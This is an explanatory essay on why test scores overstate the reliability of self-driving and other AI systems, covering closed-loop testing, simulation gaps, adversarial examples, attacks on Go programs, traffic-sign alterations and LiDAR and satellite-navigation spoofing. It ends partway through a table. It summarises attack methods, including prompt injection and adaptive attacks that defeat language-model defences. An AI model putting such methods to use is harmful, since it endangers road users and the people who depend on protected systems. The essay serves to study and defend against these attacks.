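SparseDrive's results in Singapore came from an open-loop test, which replays fixed recordings. The model proposes a path, the computer compares it with the human driver's, and the recording continues unchanged. Even after a bad plan, the next image comes from a car that a competent person is driving. In a closed-loop test, the system's actions change what happens next. *Post-Training in End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026) explains that only a closed-loop test can measure how errors accumulate, how the system interacts with other road users, and whether it recovers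 from a mistake.

An open-loop test can also mark good driving as bad. Suppose the human driver waited behind a delivery van and the model plans to pull around it. Both choices may be safe, but the test counts the distance between the two paths as error. *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026) lists this as one reason open-loop and closed-loop scores disagree.

Some models perform fairly well in replay without any view of the road. *Driving on Memory* (2026) compared a camera-based planner with two that had no camera. In closed-loop tests on 14 scenes, the planners without cameras fell much further behind than they had in replay, mainly because of collisions. In replay, every plan is given the recorded car's true motion, which is a strong hint about what its driver did next. In closed loop, that hint disappears after the first step.

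Small errors also compound once a system steers its own future. Take a model that learned from recordings of good drivers and, in situations like those recordings, gets one decision in a thousand wrong. If it makes ten decisions a second, a ten-second replay contains 100 decisions and, on average, 0.1 errors. In closed loop, one slip leaves the car a little to the left of where any recorded driver would have been, and the next decision starts from an unfamiliar position. In the worst case the model never recovers and gets every remaining decision wrong. A first error at the start of the drive then costs 100 errors, one at the second decision costs 99, and so on. The chance that the first error comes at any given decision is about one in a thousand, so the expected total is about

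0.001 × (100 + 99 + 98 + … + 1) ≈ 5

or fifty times the number in replay. With an error rate *ε* and *T* decisions, replay gives *εT* errors and the worst closed-loop case gives about *εT*²/2, so a drive twice as long has four times the errors.

A car that can recover from a slip stays much closer to the replay figure. But recordings of good drivers contain few recoveries, which is one reason to train in closed loop as well as test there. *Goal-Oriented Reactive Simulation for Closed-Loop Trajectory Prediction* (2026) trained models this way, with simulated traffic that reacts. They had up to 27.0% fewer collisions on nuScenes, and up to 79.5% fewer in a denser set of scenes, than models trained in open loop.

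Open-loop scores are still somewhat informative if they measure more than distance from the human path. *Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict Closed-Loop Driving?* (2026) compared eight driving systems' published results on an open-loop benchmark, NAVSIM, and a closed-loop one, Bench2Drive. The two rankings had a correlation of 0.90, where 1 would mean an identical order, though some systems changed places. NAVSIM's measure of progress along the route predicted the closed-loop score much better than its measure of collisions did (0.83 against 0.45), partly because Bench2Drive penalises slow driving, so very cautious systems that ranked high on NAVSIM did poorly there. A higher closed-loop score therefore doesn't necessarily mean a safer car, and eight systems is a small sample.

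### From the simulator to the road

Closed-loop tests, in which the software's actions affect what happens next, would be dangerous on a public street with a child running into the road, so most happen in simulators. Software that does well there can still fail in the real world when it encounters something the simulator didn't contain. DSIAC, an American defence research centre, calls this brittleness the simulation-to-real gap.

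Part of the gap is in the images. Newer simulators rebuild a scene from a recorded drive so that the software under test can take a different path from the original car. The images are good near the original path but become less reliable further away, where the camera never went. The tests in *NVIDIA OmniDreams* (2026) therefore count a collision or a departure from the road only if the car is within four metres of the recorded path. *AETHER* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) presents a simulator that flags each step by whether its camera and LiDAR data are still faithful. Both precautions are sensible, but they leave the test weakest just after the software has made a large error.

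The behaviour of other road users is harder to simulate accurately. If a simulator only replays recorded traffic and the tested car brakes earlier than the original did, the car behind drives into it. Li and colleagues found that replayed traffic inflates the overall collision rate but undercounts the collisions that the tested car causes.

Simulated traffic that reacts to the tested car removes most of the false crashes. In *Apollo World* (2026), it prevented about 87% of the collisions that replay had produced in ordinary scenes. But somebody has to decide how the simulated drivers react, and that choice strongly affects the results. In a set of busy scenes from the same work, the tested car's collision rate was 3.8% with the default setting, 2.1% with the most conservative road users and 15.6% with the most aggressive. Only measurements from real streets can show which setting is right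 for a particular city.

### The freezing robot

A planner can have the same flaw as replayed traffic if it treats other people as though they will never give way. *Unfreezing the Robot* (Trautman and Krause, 2010) describes the consequence for a robot that predicts where each person in a crowd will go and then looks for a path that avoids them all.

Suppose three people are walking towards a robot across a plaza eight metres wide. Each might drift sideways by up to half a metre per second in either direction. In three seconds, each could be anywhere in a band three metres wide, and three such bands can cover the whole plaza. Every path the robot considers carries a risk of collision, so it stops or swerves about looking for a way around, which is known as the freezing robot problem.

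Trautman and Krause argued that predicting people more precisely, which makes the bands narrower, isn't enough. If the three walk abreast with gaps narrower than the robot, even a perfect forecast of where they would go on their own leaves no way through. People get through such crowds all the time because someone turns a shoulder or slows down a little, and the planner doesn't account for that.

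Their solution was to predict everyone's paths jointly, including the robot's own:

probability of a set of paths ∝ *ψ* × *p*(robot's path) × *p*(person 1's path) × *p*(person 2's path) × …

The *p* terms describe where the robot and each person would probably go if considered alone. The factor *ψ* is close to zero when any two paths in the set come too near each other and close to one when they all stay apart. This makes sets in which everyone walks straight on and collides very unlikely, but not sets in which the robot edges left and one person drifts right. The robot finds the most probable set and follows its own path in it.

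Trautman and three colleagues later tested the idea in a real crowd in *Robot Navigation in Dense Human Crowds* (2013). Over 488 runs, a planner that ignored cooperation behaved unsafely more than twice as often as the original joint model, and more than three times as often as an improved version.

The joint model is also risky because it relies on people to make room, and a person looking at a phone may not. A car can reduce the risk by starting a manoeuvre slowly, watching whether the other person responds, and keeping enough distance to stop if they don't. Suitable data is also scarce. Recordings of ordinary traffic show how people respond to human drivers, but people may respond differently to a car with nobody at the wheel.

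### Merges, gestures and emergency crews

Merging into dense traffic is the freezing robot problem at higher speed. A driver who waits for a large enough gap may wait a very long time, so people edge towards the lane and expect somebody to slow down. In *From Operational Design Domain to Action*, Shinde, Hajieghrary and Hurtado (2026) of the self-driving truck company Torc separate the legal rules of the road from its norms of courtesy and predictability. They note that engineers can largely test for the legal rules, but that the norms are harder to write down. A car that obeys the law but ignores the norms can still create hazards, for instance by braking where nobody expects it.

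May Mobility's Ed Olson told Tech Brew that general-purpose vision software copes fairly well with strange objects, such as a pedestrian carrying a disco ball, but that cases that depend on human behaviour are trickier.

A Waymo recently tried to pass a rolling roadblock on a California freeway, briefly driving onto the shoulder to get past. Hogan explains in *Waymo Is Recalling Its Robotaxis* that in a rolling roadblock, a police car turns on its lights and weaves slowly across all the lanes, holding traffic back so that crews can clear the road ahead. Drivers can usually use an empty lane, but here they were supposed to stay behind the police car. Hogan had never heard of the manoeuvre before moving to California, but stayed back anyway the first time.

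Gestures are also difficult because they remain in force when the person making them is out of view, and a human driver would remember them. Waymo's second November recall followed a collision in which one of its cars had obeyed an officer directing traffic and something then briefly hid the officer, according to Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026). Waymo finished updating its software for this on November 6. Officials in four cities had already told the Police Executive Research Forum that driverless cars didn't always respond properly to officers directing traffic.

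In July 2026 the federal regulator, NHTSA, wrote to the whole driverless-vehicle industry about emergency crews. Its announcement, *Trump’s Transportation Department to AV Developers*, describes a "clear pattern" in which driverless vehicles drove into active emergency scenes, blocked ambulances and firefighters, or failed to respond to flares, smoke and traffic cones. The letter gives no count of incidents, so nobody can use it to calculate a rate or to compare driverless vehicles with human drivers, who also get in the way of ambulances. The Next Web's *NHTSA demands autonomous vehicle companies fix first responder interference* quotes the agency's administrator, Jonathan Morrison, who rejected in advance the excuse that emergency scenes are unusual, writing that they "are not rare or extreme 'edge cases.'" A large city has them every day, and a company can rehearse them with the local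 fire department before it starts service there.

### People who test, block or vandalise robotaxis

Police officers and firefighters want a robotaxi to do the right thing, but other people learn how it reacts and take advantage. A pedestrian who is confident that it will stop may step out in front of it more readily than in front of a human driver, who might be looking the other way. The pedestrian means no harm, but the car's caution has led to situations that its earlier test results didn't cover.

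In the summer of 2023, activists in San Francisco who objected to robotaxis immobilised them by putting traffic cones on their hoods. This needed no technical skill. It worked because the cars were designed to stop when something seemed wrong, and nobody was inside to get out and remove the cone.

Outright destruction has less to do with AI, since any car can be set on fire. A crowd in San Francisco's Chinatown smashed and burned an empty Waymo in February 2024, and people burned several more during protests in Los Angeles in June 2025. Waymo then temporarily withdrew its cars from the area. But a human driver might have turned around on seeing the crowd, or crept forward until people moved aside, while a car that will not drive towards people is easy to surround.

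These cases differ from ordinary traffic in intent. A careless pedestrian steps out for reasons unrelated to the software, so a company can estimate from its records how often that will happen. Someone who uses a traffic cone against a car does so because the car will fail, and can repeat it, as can anyone who has seen the video. This also breaks the fourth assumption, that nobody chooses inputs to cause failure. Hogan raises a subtler case, in which a stranger poses as a traffic officer and waves a robotaxi through a red light. Who is giving the hand signals matters more as cars get better at obeying them.

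A company could make its cars harder to block by making them less likely to stop. But their cameras may be unable to distinguish a person who steps out to block the car from one who has tripped off the kerb.

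## How an opponent differs from bad luck

The fourth assumption behind a test score is that nobody picks inputs to cause failure. When snow or a strange junction breaks one of the earlier assumptions, hard inputs occur more often than the testers expected. An opponent can do much more damage by finding the system's weakest point and attacking it every time.

### Average loss and worst loss

Let *x* stand for one input, such as a camera image, and *L*(*x*) for the loss when the system receives it. The loss might be 0 for a correct response, 1 for a wrong one, and more than 1 for a dangerous one. If *p*(*x*) is the chance that ordinary use produces that input, then

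average loss = *p*(*x*₁)*L*(*x*₁) + *p*(*x*₂)*L*(*x*₂) + *p*(*x*₃)*L*(*x*₃) + …

An opponent does not draw inputs at random according to *p*. If *A* is the set of inputs that the opponent can produce, the most harm one input can do is

worst loss = the largest *L*(*x*) for any *x* in *A*.

The second formula has no *p*, so it doesn't matter how rare the bad input is in ordinary use. It only has to be in *A*, and the opponent has to find it.

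Many real cases combine the two. Someone who puts stickers on stop signs decides what the signs look like but not which ones a car will pass. If *A*(*x*) is the set of altered versions of sign *x* that this person could produce, including the untouched sign, then

loss under attack = *p*(*x*₁) × (largest *L* in *A*(*x*₁)) + *p*(*x*₂) × (largest *L* in *A*(*x*₂)) + …

Suppose a system misreads 1% of ordinary signs and would misread another 30% if someone added the right pattern of stickers to each. If each misreading counts as a loss of 1, the average loss is 0.01 on ordinary signs and 0.31 under attack. An "adversarial example" is an input that someone has altered on purpose so that a model misreads it.

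### One failure in 10,000

Take a system that fails on one input in 10,000, the rate that Wiesbrock thought might be perfectly satisfactory. An opponent who tries 30,000 independent inputs will find at least one failure with probability

1 − (1 − 0.0001)^30,000 ≈ 1 − e^(−3) ≈ 0.95.

If a system fails at rate *F*, an opponent needs about 3/*F* tries for a 95% chance of at least one success, which is the rule of three in reverse.

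If a system fails on one input in 10,000, an ordinary customer who uses it 10,000 times can expect one failure. An opponent who has found a bad input can submit it 10,000 times and get 10,000 failures, as long as the system responds the same way each time and nobody fixes it. The failure rate then depends on how hard someone has searched, so it is no longer a fixed property of the system. An opponent who tries inputs at random has about a 10% chance of finding a failure in 1,000 tries and about a 63% chance in 10,000.

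To keep the opponent's chance of finding a failure to 5% over 30,000 tries, the system would have to fail on no more than about one input in 585,000. Demonstrating that rate would take about 1.75 million tests without a failure.

Even those tests would only cover an opponent who guesses at random, and most opponents can do better. If they have a copy of the model, they can calculate which small changes to an image would most increase the model's error, make them, and repeat. Without a copy, they can send it images and learn from its answers. Recent methods of this kind usually need fewer than 1,000 queries to fool a classifier, according to *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a guide from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST).

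### Threat models

No system can withstand an opponent with unlimited powers, so engineers begin with a threat model, a description of the opponent that usually covers its goal, knowledge, access and budget.

Besides causing a crash, an attacker may want to hide something from a system or make its operators lose faith in it, according to Marcus Comiter's *Attacking Artificial Intelligence* (Belfer Center, 2019). For example, an attacker could make a security camera report passing cats as intruders until the owners switch it off, and then walk in.

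An attacker's knowledge of a model ranges from a complete copy (a white-box attack) to almost nothing (a black-box attack). Keeping the model secret may help less than expected. Zhang, Hartnett and colleagues (2022) tested this in *Operational Feasibility of Adversarial Attacks Against Artificial Intelligence*, a study from the American research organisation RAND. They used a simple program that sorted small pictures into ten kinds with 73% accuracy. An attacker with a complete copy cut the accuracy to 8%. An attacker who had neither the training data nor the design, and had to practise on a stand-in model, still cut it to 18%. The researchers warn that other models may give different results.

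Access means what the opponent can reach, which may be the training data, the software or only the scene in front of the camera. Budget covers money, computing power, time and the number of tries before someone notices. An opponent may get thousands of tries against a free online service but only one against a missile's sensor.

Vassilev and colleagues classify attacks by the type of AI system, the stage at which the attack happens, and the attacker's goals, capabilities and knowledge. They separate predictive systems, which label or forecast things, from generative systems, which produce text or images.

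| Kind of attack | When it happens | What the attacker needs | What it can do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evasion | In use | Control of an input, or the ability to query the model | Make the system misread that input |
| Poisoning | Mostly in training | Control of some training data, the model or its code | Make the system fail generally, on chosen cases, or whenever a hidden trigger appears |
| Privacy attack | In use | The ability to query the model | Reveal training data or details of the model |
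| Energy-latency attack | In use | The ability to query the model | Slow the service down for other users |
| Direct prompting (generative systems) | In use | The ability to write to the model | Get around limits on what the model will do |
| Indirect prompt injection (generative systems) | In use | Control of material that the model reads | Make the model obey hidden instructions |

The guide leaves out ordinary hacking of the computers that run a model, because other security guides cover it. It also contrasts machine learning with cryptography, where experts can often prove that a method is secure under stated conditions. Nobody has comparable proofs for widely used machine-learning methods, so engineers adopt many defences simply because they seem to work.

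### Why known attacks are a weak test

Suppose a company tests its defence against a collection of published attacks, *K*. These are only some of the attacks in *A*, so

largest loss in *K* ≤ largest loss in *A*.

A successful attack in the test proves that a weakness exists. But if every attack in the tested set *K* fails, the worst loss could still be any size, because the dangerous attack may be one that nobody has published.

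The gap is often large because defenders know *K* while designing the defence, and may have trained the model on it. A real opponent can respond to the finished defence. Security researchers therefore use adaptive attacks, which they redesign for each defence. For example, some defences stop an attacker from calculating which changes to an image would do most harm. The harmful changes still exist, and an attacker who estimates them another way can use them.

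This has happened repeatedly with image classifiers. *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* (2026) reports that researchers got past all ten of ten methods for detecting altered images. They later found that seven of nine defences from a leading 2018 conference relied on hiding this information, and defeated all seven. A further study broke all 13 defences it examined from 2018 to 2020. *Dashed Line Defense* (2026) shows the same problem in newer add-on defences. In privacy research, *Adaptive Model Inversion Attacks Generalize a Privacy-Robustness Tradeoff* (2026) found that fixed attacks had made some defences against the reconstruction of training data look better than they were.

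*The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025), by researchers at OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and elsewhere, applied the same kind of test to 12 published defences for language models. The originally reported attack success rates were near zero for most of these defences, but adaptive attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the 12. The researchers also held a competition with over 500 participants, who succeeded in every scenario, whereas a fixed set of older attacks succeeded in none.

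Nasr and colleagues gave their attackers a lot of computing power because they wanted to know whether the defences could be broken at all, so their results don't show that anyone could break them with little computing power. They also tested each defence by itself, while a company might use several together. But the study is still strong evidence against accepting a near-zero attack success rate measured on a fixed list of attacks.

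### Superhuman Go programs

In the board game Go, players place stones to surround territory and capture each other's stones. Resisting an opponent should be easy in Go, because the rules limit *A* to legal moves and the best programs play far better than any human.

In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) attacked KataGo, then the strongest publicly available Go program. They trained a second program against fixed copies of KataGo. This program could query KataGo's neural network on any position but had no access to the network's weights. It won 97% of 1,000 games against KataGo set to play well above the level of the best human players. Its training used about 14% as much computing power as KataGo's.

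The attacking program was bad enough at Go that amateurs could beat it. It won by luring KataGo into forming a large ring of stones and then capturing them all. KataGo typically estimated its chance of winning at above 99% for most of the game, and the estimate often dropped only one move before the capture. Deeper search helped somewhat, but KataGo still lost 36 of 50 games when it searched so deeply that a move could take over an hour on a good home computer.

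One of the researchers, an expert player, learned the trick from the game records and then won more than 90% of his games against a top-ranked KataGo bot without help from a computer. Enthusiasts and professionals had been playing KataGo since 2019, but as far as the researchers knew, nobody had exploited this weakness before. Three years of ordinary games had given a good measure of KataGo's average strength without exposing the weakness.

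KataGo's developers responded by starting a small share of its practice games from ring positions. The original attacker then lost all 50 games against one of the retrained versions. But after more training, the attacker won 47% of games against that version, even with KataGo searching much more deeply.

Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested three defences against newly trained attackers. The results below are for the same deep search setting of 65,536 steps per move.

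| Defence | Games won by a new attacker |
|---|---|
| More practice on positions from known attacks | 56% |
| Nine rounds of training an attacker and then a defender | 42% |
| A different type of neural network | 78% |

Most of the reliable attacks were still ways of capturing a ring. People could deal with the variations easily, but the programs couldn't.

The defences did make attacks harder. Another attacker, which used less than 5% of the defender's computing power, won 81% of games against the program from the nine-round defence at a low search setting. It won only 4% when that program searched eight times as deeply. Tseng and colleagues also found that defending against any one fixed attack took little computing power, so training on a large enough collection of attacks might work. These results, from 2022 to 2024, show that a program can be far better than people on average and still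 have a weakness that a person can exploit, though they don't show that the problem is permanent.

### The case that opponents have cheaper means

An opponent who wants to hide a truck has no particular reason to attack the AI looking for it, since a tarpaulin may be enough. Zhang and colleagues at RAND made the main version of this objection in 2022. They imagined an enemy trying to hide a valuable vehicle from American AI systems that analyse aerial photographs, radar images and intercepted speech. They concluded that most attacks on such systems were impractical, and that simpler methods often worked better.

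The RAND researchers assumed that the enemy would have to change something physical rather than the pixels in a drone's video. One reason was that changing the pixels would first require breaking into the military's network, and an enemy who had managed that could do more destructive things.

They tested this by driving a Jeep through high desert with printed patterns attached, while a drone filmed it from up to 400 feet. They designed the patterns with complete knowledge of the three detection models, which favoured the attacker. When they added patterns to images digitally, detection rates fell almost to zero. The printed patterns also disrupted detection at low altitude, but stopped working above about 100 feet because the camera could no longer make them out. The researchers estimated that the enemy would need patterns at least the size of a football field at realistic surveillance distances.

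They also calculated that even a pattern that worked 99% of the time wouldn't hide a moving vehicle. At 30 frames a second, the AI would still identify it once every 3.3 seconds on average, which is enough to track it. But they acknowledge that this assumes errors in different frames are independent. Frames a thirtieth of a second apart are almost identical, so a pattern that works in one will probably work in the next, and the gaps between sightings could be much longer.

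In their test on speech, a program identified speakers in Mandarin recordings with 82% accuracy on average. A sophisticated method, which added a specially calculated, barely audible disturbance, reduced this to 70%. Crude methods reduced it more. Adding static brought accuracy down to 56%, and lowering the sampling rate, which removes some of the sound data, brought it down to 32%.

The comparison is a little unfair, because the calculated disturbance was designed to fool programs that transcribe speech, not ones that identify speakers. It was also much harder to detect than the crude changes. The RAND researchers mentioned newer attacks that had succeeded 70% to 100% of the time through loudspeakers in laboratories, and thought attacks on speech systems might be approaching practical use.

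Evidence from crime supports the idea that opponents prefer simple methods. Vassilev and colleagues describe a study of 4,600 web pages that a commercial phishing detector had marked as uncertain. The study found 100 cases in which someone had altered images to fool the detector, mostly by cropping, masking or blurring them. In a $2.5 million benefits fraud case, prosecutors said a man had used wigs to get past a face recognition service.

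### Comiter's argument and the remaining disputes

Comiter's report for the Belfer Center, a research centre at Harvard, takes nearly the opposite view. It argues that an attack on AI can take as little as a few pieces of tape on a stop sign, and that such attacks exploit the way models learn. A programmer can correct a bug in ordinary software, but a model learns patterns from a finite set of examples, and those patterns can break when someone introduces a variation the examples didn't include. Comiter thinks the attacker has a built-in advantage because the possible variations are endless.

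The argument from endless variations is weaker than it sounds, because there are also infinitely many ways to deface a stop sign without fooling anybody, and the attacker has to find one that works within budget. Experiments, including the Go attacks and RAND's own tests with digital images, support Comiter better. Whether tape on a real sign would cause a crash also depends on the rest of the car, which the next section discusses.

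Some of the disagreement is about definitions. Zhang and colleagues at RAND counted only attacks that use AI techniques to fool a model, while Comiter counted any deliberate manipulation that makes an AI system malfunction. Blurring a logo is an easy way to get past a phishing detector, and it is an AI attack under Comiter's definition but an alternative to one under RAND's. The detector fails under both definitions, so RAND's objection is useful for deciding which defences to pay for first, but it doesn't make the system any more reliable.

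Other disputes are about facts, and the answers differ between systems. An enemy may have no easy way to put an image into a military network, but anyone can upload one to a social media site. RAND's study also left out decoys, which make a system detect things that aren't there, and attacks delivered through hacking. For someone who has access to the computers, ordinary hacking is often more practical than a calculated attack on the model, according to *Surveying the Operational Cybersecurity and Supply Chain Threat Landscape* (2025). The National Academies' *AI Technical Risks Under Operational Conditions* (2023) calls strong cyber defence the first line of protection against many, and probably most, attacks on US Air Force AI.

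RAND and Comiter also disagree about how much an opponent has to know about the target. Zhang and colleagues at RAND say attacks are hard to design partly because attackers need to know a lot, since the most effective attacks use the model's internal settings or its training data. But in their own test with small pictures, an attacker who had neither did almost as much damage, though it took more work. Comiter argues that an attacker can build a copy of the model from similar data, or learn enough about the model from its answers.

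The skill needed to carry out an attack may be falling. Comiter was already pointing to free software for crafting attacks in 2019. *AutoAdvExBench* (2025) introduced a test of whether language models could break image defences without human help, and described this as hard but within reach. Language models have become much better at programming since then, so anyone with a subscription to one may soon be able to create an attack that once needed a specialist. They would still need more than software to get a pattern in front of a distant camera.

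It is also unclear how quickly defenders can recover. The RAND researchers argue that an attack works only once if the defender discovers it, because retraining a model against a specific example is easy. In one of their simulations, adding metal reflectors to vehicles reduced a radar model's detection score from 57 to 32, and retraining brought it back to 56. But when an attack hides something, the defender has little reason to look for the attack. Retraining may also stop only the version of the attack that the defender has seen. KataGo's developers knew about the ring trick and had records of the games, but new versions of the trick still beat their program more than a year after they began training it to resist them.

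## Spoofed sensors and altered road scenes

The fifth assumption behind a test score is that the sensors, data and software are what they seem. This assumption can fail even when the sensor hardware works perfectly, because sensors respond to whatever light or radio waves reach them. An opponent may have sent or redirected those waves, or changed the scene they came from.

### What each sensor measures

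A camera records the colour and brightness of light from each direction but not distance, so a life-size photograph of a pedestrian can produce almost the same pixels as a real pedestrian. Software has to work out what is there from patterns it learned in training, and an adversarial example exploits those patterns. For example, a few patches on a stop sign may change the features a model relies on while people still see a stop sign. Zhang and colleagues' survey of sensor attacks, which covers 121 papers, also describes attacks that use projectors, infrared light, lasers, and sound that disturbs a camera's stabiliser and blurs the image.

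The opponent's main difficulty is that a printed pattern stays the same while the camera's view of it changes. Attack designers try to compensate by choosing a pattern that works on average over many distances, angles and lighting conditions, but it can still fail at a particular distance.

LiDAR sends out a laser pulse and times the echo. If *c* is the speed of light and *Δt* the delay, the distance is

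*d* = *c* × *Δt* / 2.

A LiDAR echo that returns after 200 billionths of a second indicates a surface 30 metres away. This calculation assumes that the echo came from the sensor's own pulse and that the pulse travelled in a straight line. If another laser sends a false echo that arrives 100 billionths of a second early, the surface appears 15 metres too close. Interference can also mask the real echoes. *A Survey on Adversarial Robustness of LiDAR-based Machine Learning Perception* (Kim and Kaur, 2024) explains that a LiDAR system treats a missing echo as empty space, so it misses an object whose echoes are lost.

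A mirror can mislead the sensor without any electronics, because distances are calculated as if each pulse travelled in a straight line. If a pulse hits a mirror 10 metres away, bounces to a wall 5 metres from the mirror, and returns by the same route, the sensor records a surface 15 metres straight ahead, behind the mirror, where there may be nothing. If the mirror sends the pulse into the sky instead, the sensor misses whatever is behind the mirror. Yahia, Alla and colleagues (2025), in *Seeing is Deceiving*, tried this on a test vehicle running Autoware, an open-source driving system, and the phantom obstacles caused false emergency braking.

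An attacker with a laser has to hit a small moving sensor. Faking a nearby object is harder than faking a distant one, because a real nearby object returns many closely spaced points. Some newer LiDARs vary the timing of their pulses or give them a signature, which lets them reject many signals that did not come from their own pulses.

GNSS satellites broadcast their positions and the exact time. A receiver works out its distance from each satellite from how long the signal took. Its own clock is slightly wrong, so for each satellite

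measured distance = true distance + *c* × clock error.

The receiver has to solve for three coordinates and its clock error, so it needs signals from at least four satellites. Radio waves travel about 300 metres in a millionth of a second, so small changes in arrival time can move the calculated position a long way.

Satellite navigation signals travel roughly 20,000 kilometres and are extremely weak when they arrive. A receiver can pick them out of the background noise only by matching them to a known pattern. A nearby jammer needs little power to add enough noise to hide that pattern. The receiver then loses its position, but the vehicle can at least detect that something is wrong.

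Spoofing is harder to do than jamming and harder to notice. The opponent transmits imitation satellite signals that make the receiver calculate a plausible but false position. Zhang and colleagues explain that the imitations have to match the real signals in frequency, phase and timing. In a "carry-off" attack, they gradually overpower the real signals and then shift the calculated position away from the true one. A vehicle that rejects sudden jumps of more than five metres may still accept an error that grows by ten centimetres a second, or six metres in a minute. Noise and incomplete knowledge of the receiver usually limit the opponent's precision to a few metres, and many vehicles also compare GNSS with other sensors. Jamming and spoofing are no longer only military problems, since airliners and ships near conflict zones encounter both.

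### From a false reading to a crash

Zhang and colleagues mapped how each kind of attack could lead from a false reading to physical harm, and noted what must be true at each step.

An opponent could use a laser to make a robotaxi detect a car that isn't there. To cause hard braking directly, the false car would have to be very close, and it is difficult to fake one convincingly within five metres of a modern sensor. But the opponent might place it further away and make it seem to move. If the detector picks it up in scan after scan, the tracker combines the detections into one moving object. The prediction software then extends the object's path into the robotaxi's lane, and the planner brakes to avoid a collision predicted in a few seconds.

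The same steps can also stop an attack. Trackers tolerate an occasional missed detection, so hiding a pedestrian for one frame achieves nothing. Apollo, an open-source driving system from the Chinese company Baidu, smooths each object's recorded motion before predicting its path, and may make no prediction for an object that is hardly moving. An attack meant to make a parked car appear to be pulling out could therefore work on a prediction model in a laboratory but fail against Apollo.

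The researchers tested three less familiar kinds of error on recorded drives from nuScenes. In one, a nearby car's label flipped between "car" and "motorcycle". After half a second the tracker discarded the car's history, and the system stopped predicting where the car would go. In another, a one-second delay in the LiDAR data made the system miss a vehicle 10 metres ahead. These are open-loop results, so they show how errors spread but not whether a real car would have crashed.

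Many published success rates are for attacks on a single component. Zhang and colleagues' survey classified 59 attacks on object detection or localisation, only four of which researchers had tested against sensor fusion, where a vehicle combines readings from several sensors. The survey leaves out cars that use a single network to turn camera images into steering commands, in which the intermediate checks may be different or absent.

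### Altered signs and commercial cars

Comiter's argument that a few pieces of tape on a stop sign could defeat an AI system relied on research models. In *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*, Wang, Xie and colleagues (2024) tested whether such attacks work on cars on sale to the public. They borrowed or rented four recent cars from leading brands, each with a camera system that shows the driver the signs it has recognised. One car recognised both stop signs and speed limits, one recognised only stop signs, and two recognised only speed limits, which gave five functions to attack.

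The researchers chose three published methods for hiding a sign from a detector and reproduced them, since none of the original teams had released its code. They had no access to the cars' software, so they designed each attack on two publicly available models. Three methods, two models and five functions gave 30 combinations. They drove past each altered sign three times.

| Method | Success on unfamiliar models in the original paper | Combinations that worked on the cars |
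|---|---|---|
| RP₂ | 18.9% | 1 of 10 |
| SIB | 46.1% | 1 of 10 |
| FTE | 89.8% | 0 of 10 |
| All three | 51.6% on average | 2 of 30 (6.67%) |

Two combinations worked, both against stop-sign recognition in the same car, and each succeeded on all three runs. That car still recognised every altered speed-limit sign. The other 28 combinations had no effect. The method with the best published record failed in every test, although its inventors had reported fooling a commercial car.

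With only three runs, the true success rate behind a reported "100%" could be considerably lower. An attack that works only 37% of the time would still have a 5% chance of succeeding three times in a row. Likewise, three failures can't rule out an attack that works up to 63% of the time. The overall pattern is more convincing than any single set of three runs, because the failures were spread over four cars and all three methods. The researchers estimate that their results apply to at least a third of the sign-recognition systems sold in the United States in 2023, but this counts every car sold by five brands, and they tested only one model from each of four.

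Attacks may work better in laboratories than on cars partly because of the networks researchers choose to test. Pavlitska, Müller and Zöllner (2024), in *Evaluating Adversarial Attacks on Traffic Sign Classifiers beyond Standard Baselines*, found that the standard networks used in many papers on sign attacks are much easier to fool than general-purpose image classifiers. They also printed altered stop signs and moved a camera towards them. The results varied so much with the network and its training data that a single success rate for "traffic-sign attacks" means very little. The smallest standard network misclassified signs with an inconspicuous alteration in 100% of cases when trained on American signs, but in only 1.71% when trained on German signs. Another network resisted both alterations tested when trained on American signs, but always misclassified signs with the more visible one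 when trained on German signs.

### Cars that remember signs

Wang and colleagues suspected that the cars' memory was another reason for the low success rate. They parked each car in front of a sign for one to three seconds, hid the sign for up to a minute, and then drove past the spot. Three of the four cars still registered the sign. This design is sensible because a stop sign still applies when a lorry briefly blocks it.

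Memory makes it harder to hide a sign. If the car gets *m* chances to see a sign and the attack works at each one with probability *s*, then

chance of hiding a real sign = *s*^*m*

chance of making a false sign appear = 1 − (1 − *s*)^*m*.

If an attack has a 90% chance of success at each of ten independent moments, it will hide a real sign at all ten about 35% of the time (0.9^10). An attack that makes a false sign appear fails only if all ten attempts fail, a chance of one in ten billion. Even at 20% per moment, a false sign would appear at least once about 89% of the time, while a real sign would almost never stay hidden throughout.

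Real moments are not independent, because glare or a bad viewing angle that spoils an attack at one moment will probably spoil it at the next. If the attack always succeeded or failed at all ten moments together, both kinds of attack would work 90% of the time. Real cases would usually fall between this extreme and full independence, which puts the chance of hiding the sign between 35% and 90%, and the chance of making one appear between 90% and nearly 100%.

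Wang and colleagues applied a similar formula to attacks designed with full knowledge of the target model. One such attack, RP₂, hid a stop sign in 56.8% of camera frames on average, but in only 10% at five to ten metres. Once they allowed for memory, its estimated success rate fell to 6.6%. Another attack, SIB, had estimated success rates of 45.1% for hiding a sign and 87.6% for creating a false one. Their formula also treats moments as independent, and they did not test false signs on the commercial cars.

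Memory can't explain all the results, because the one car without it resisted all six attacks on its stop-sign recognition, and the car that the attacks fooled did have it. The tests' low speed may also have favoured the cars. The researchers drove at 5 mph for safety, and at that speed a sign 50 metres away stays in view for about 22 seconds. At 30 mph it would be in view for less than four. If the attack has a 90% chance of hiding the sign in each second, the sign stays hidden for the whole approach about 10% of the time at 5 mph and about 66% at 30 mph.

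These were driver-assistance systems in cars with human drivers. A robotaxi often already has the stop signs in its map, and Zhang and colleagues list missing map data as a condition for a misread sign to cause a traffic violation. A temporary sign at a construction site won't be on the map, so the car depends more on its camera there.

### False positions

To use a map, a self-driving car must know its position on it. Many find their position by comparing their latest LiDAR scan with a stored map or with earlier scans, shifting and turning the new scan until walls, poles and kerbs line up. In *SLAMSpoof*, Nagata, Koide and colleagues (2025) attacked this step with a roadside laser that could corrupt about 80 degrees of the sensor's view.

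Corrupting part of the view does little on a street surrounded by buildings, because the remaining walls still keep the scan aligned. In an open area, the useful features may all lie in one direction, and losing them can let the scan slip out of alignment. The researchers therefore calculated where on a route the matching would be weakest, and tested three widely used localisation programs on a ground robot.

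| Type of attack | KISS-ICP | A-LOAM | hdl_localization |
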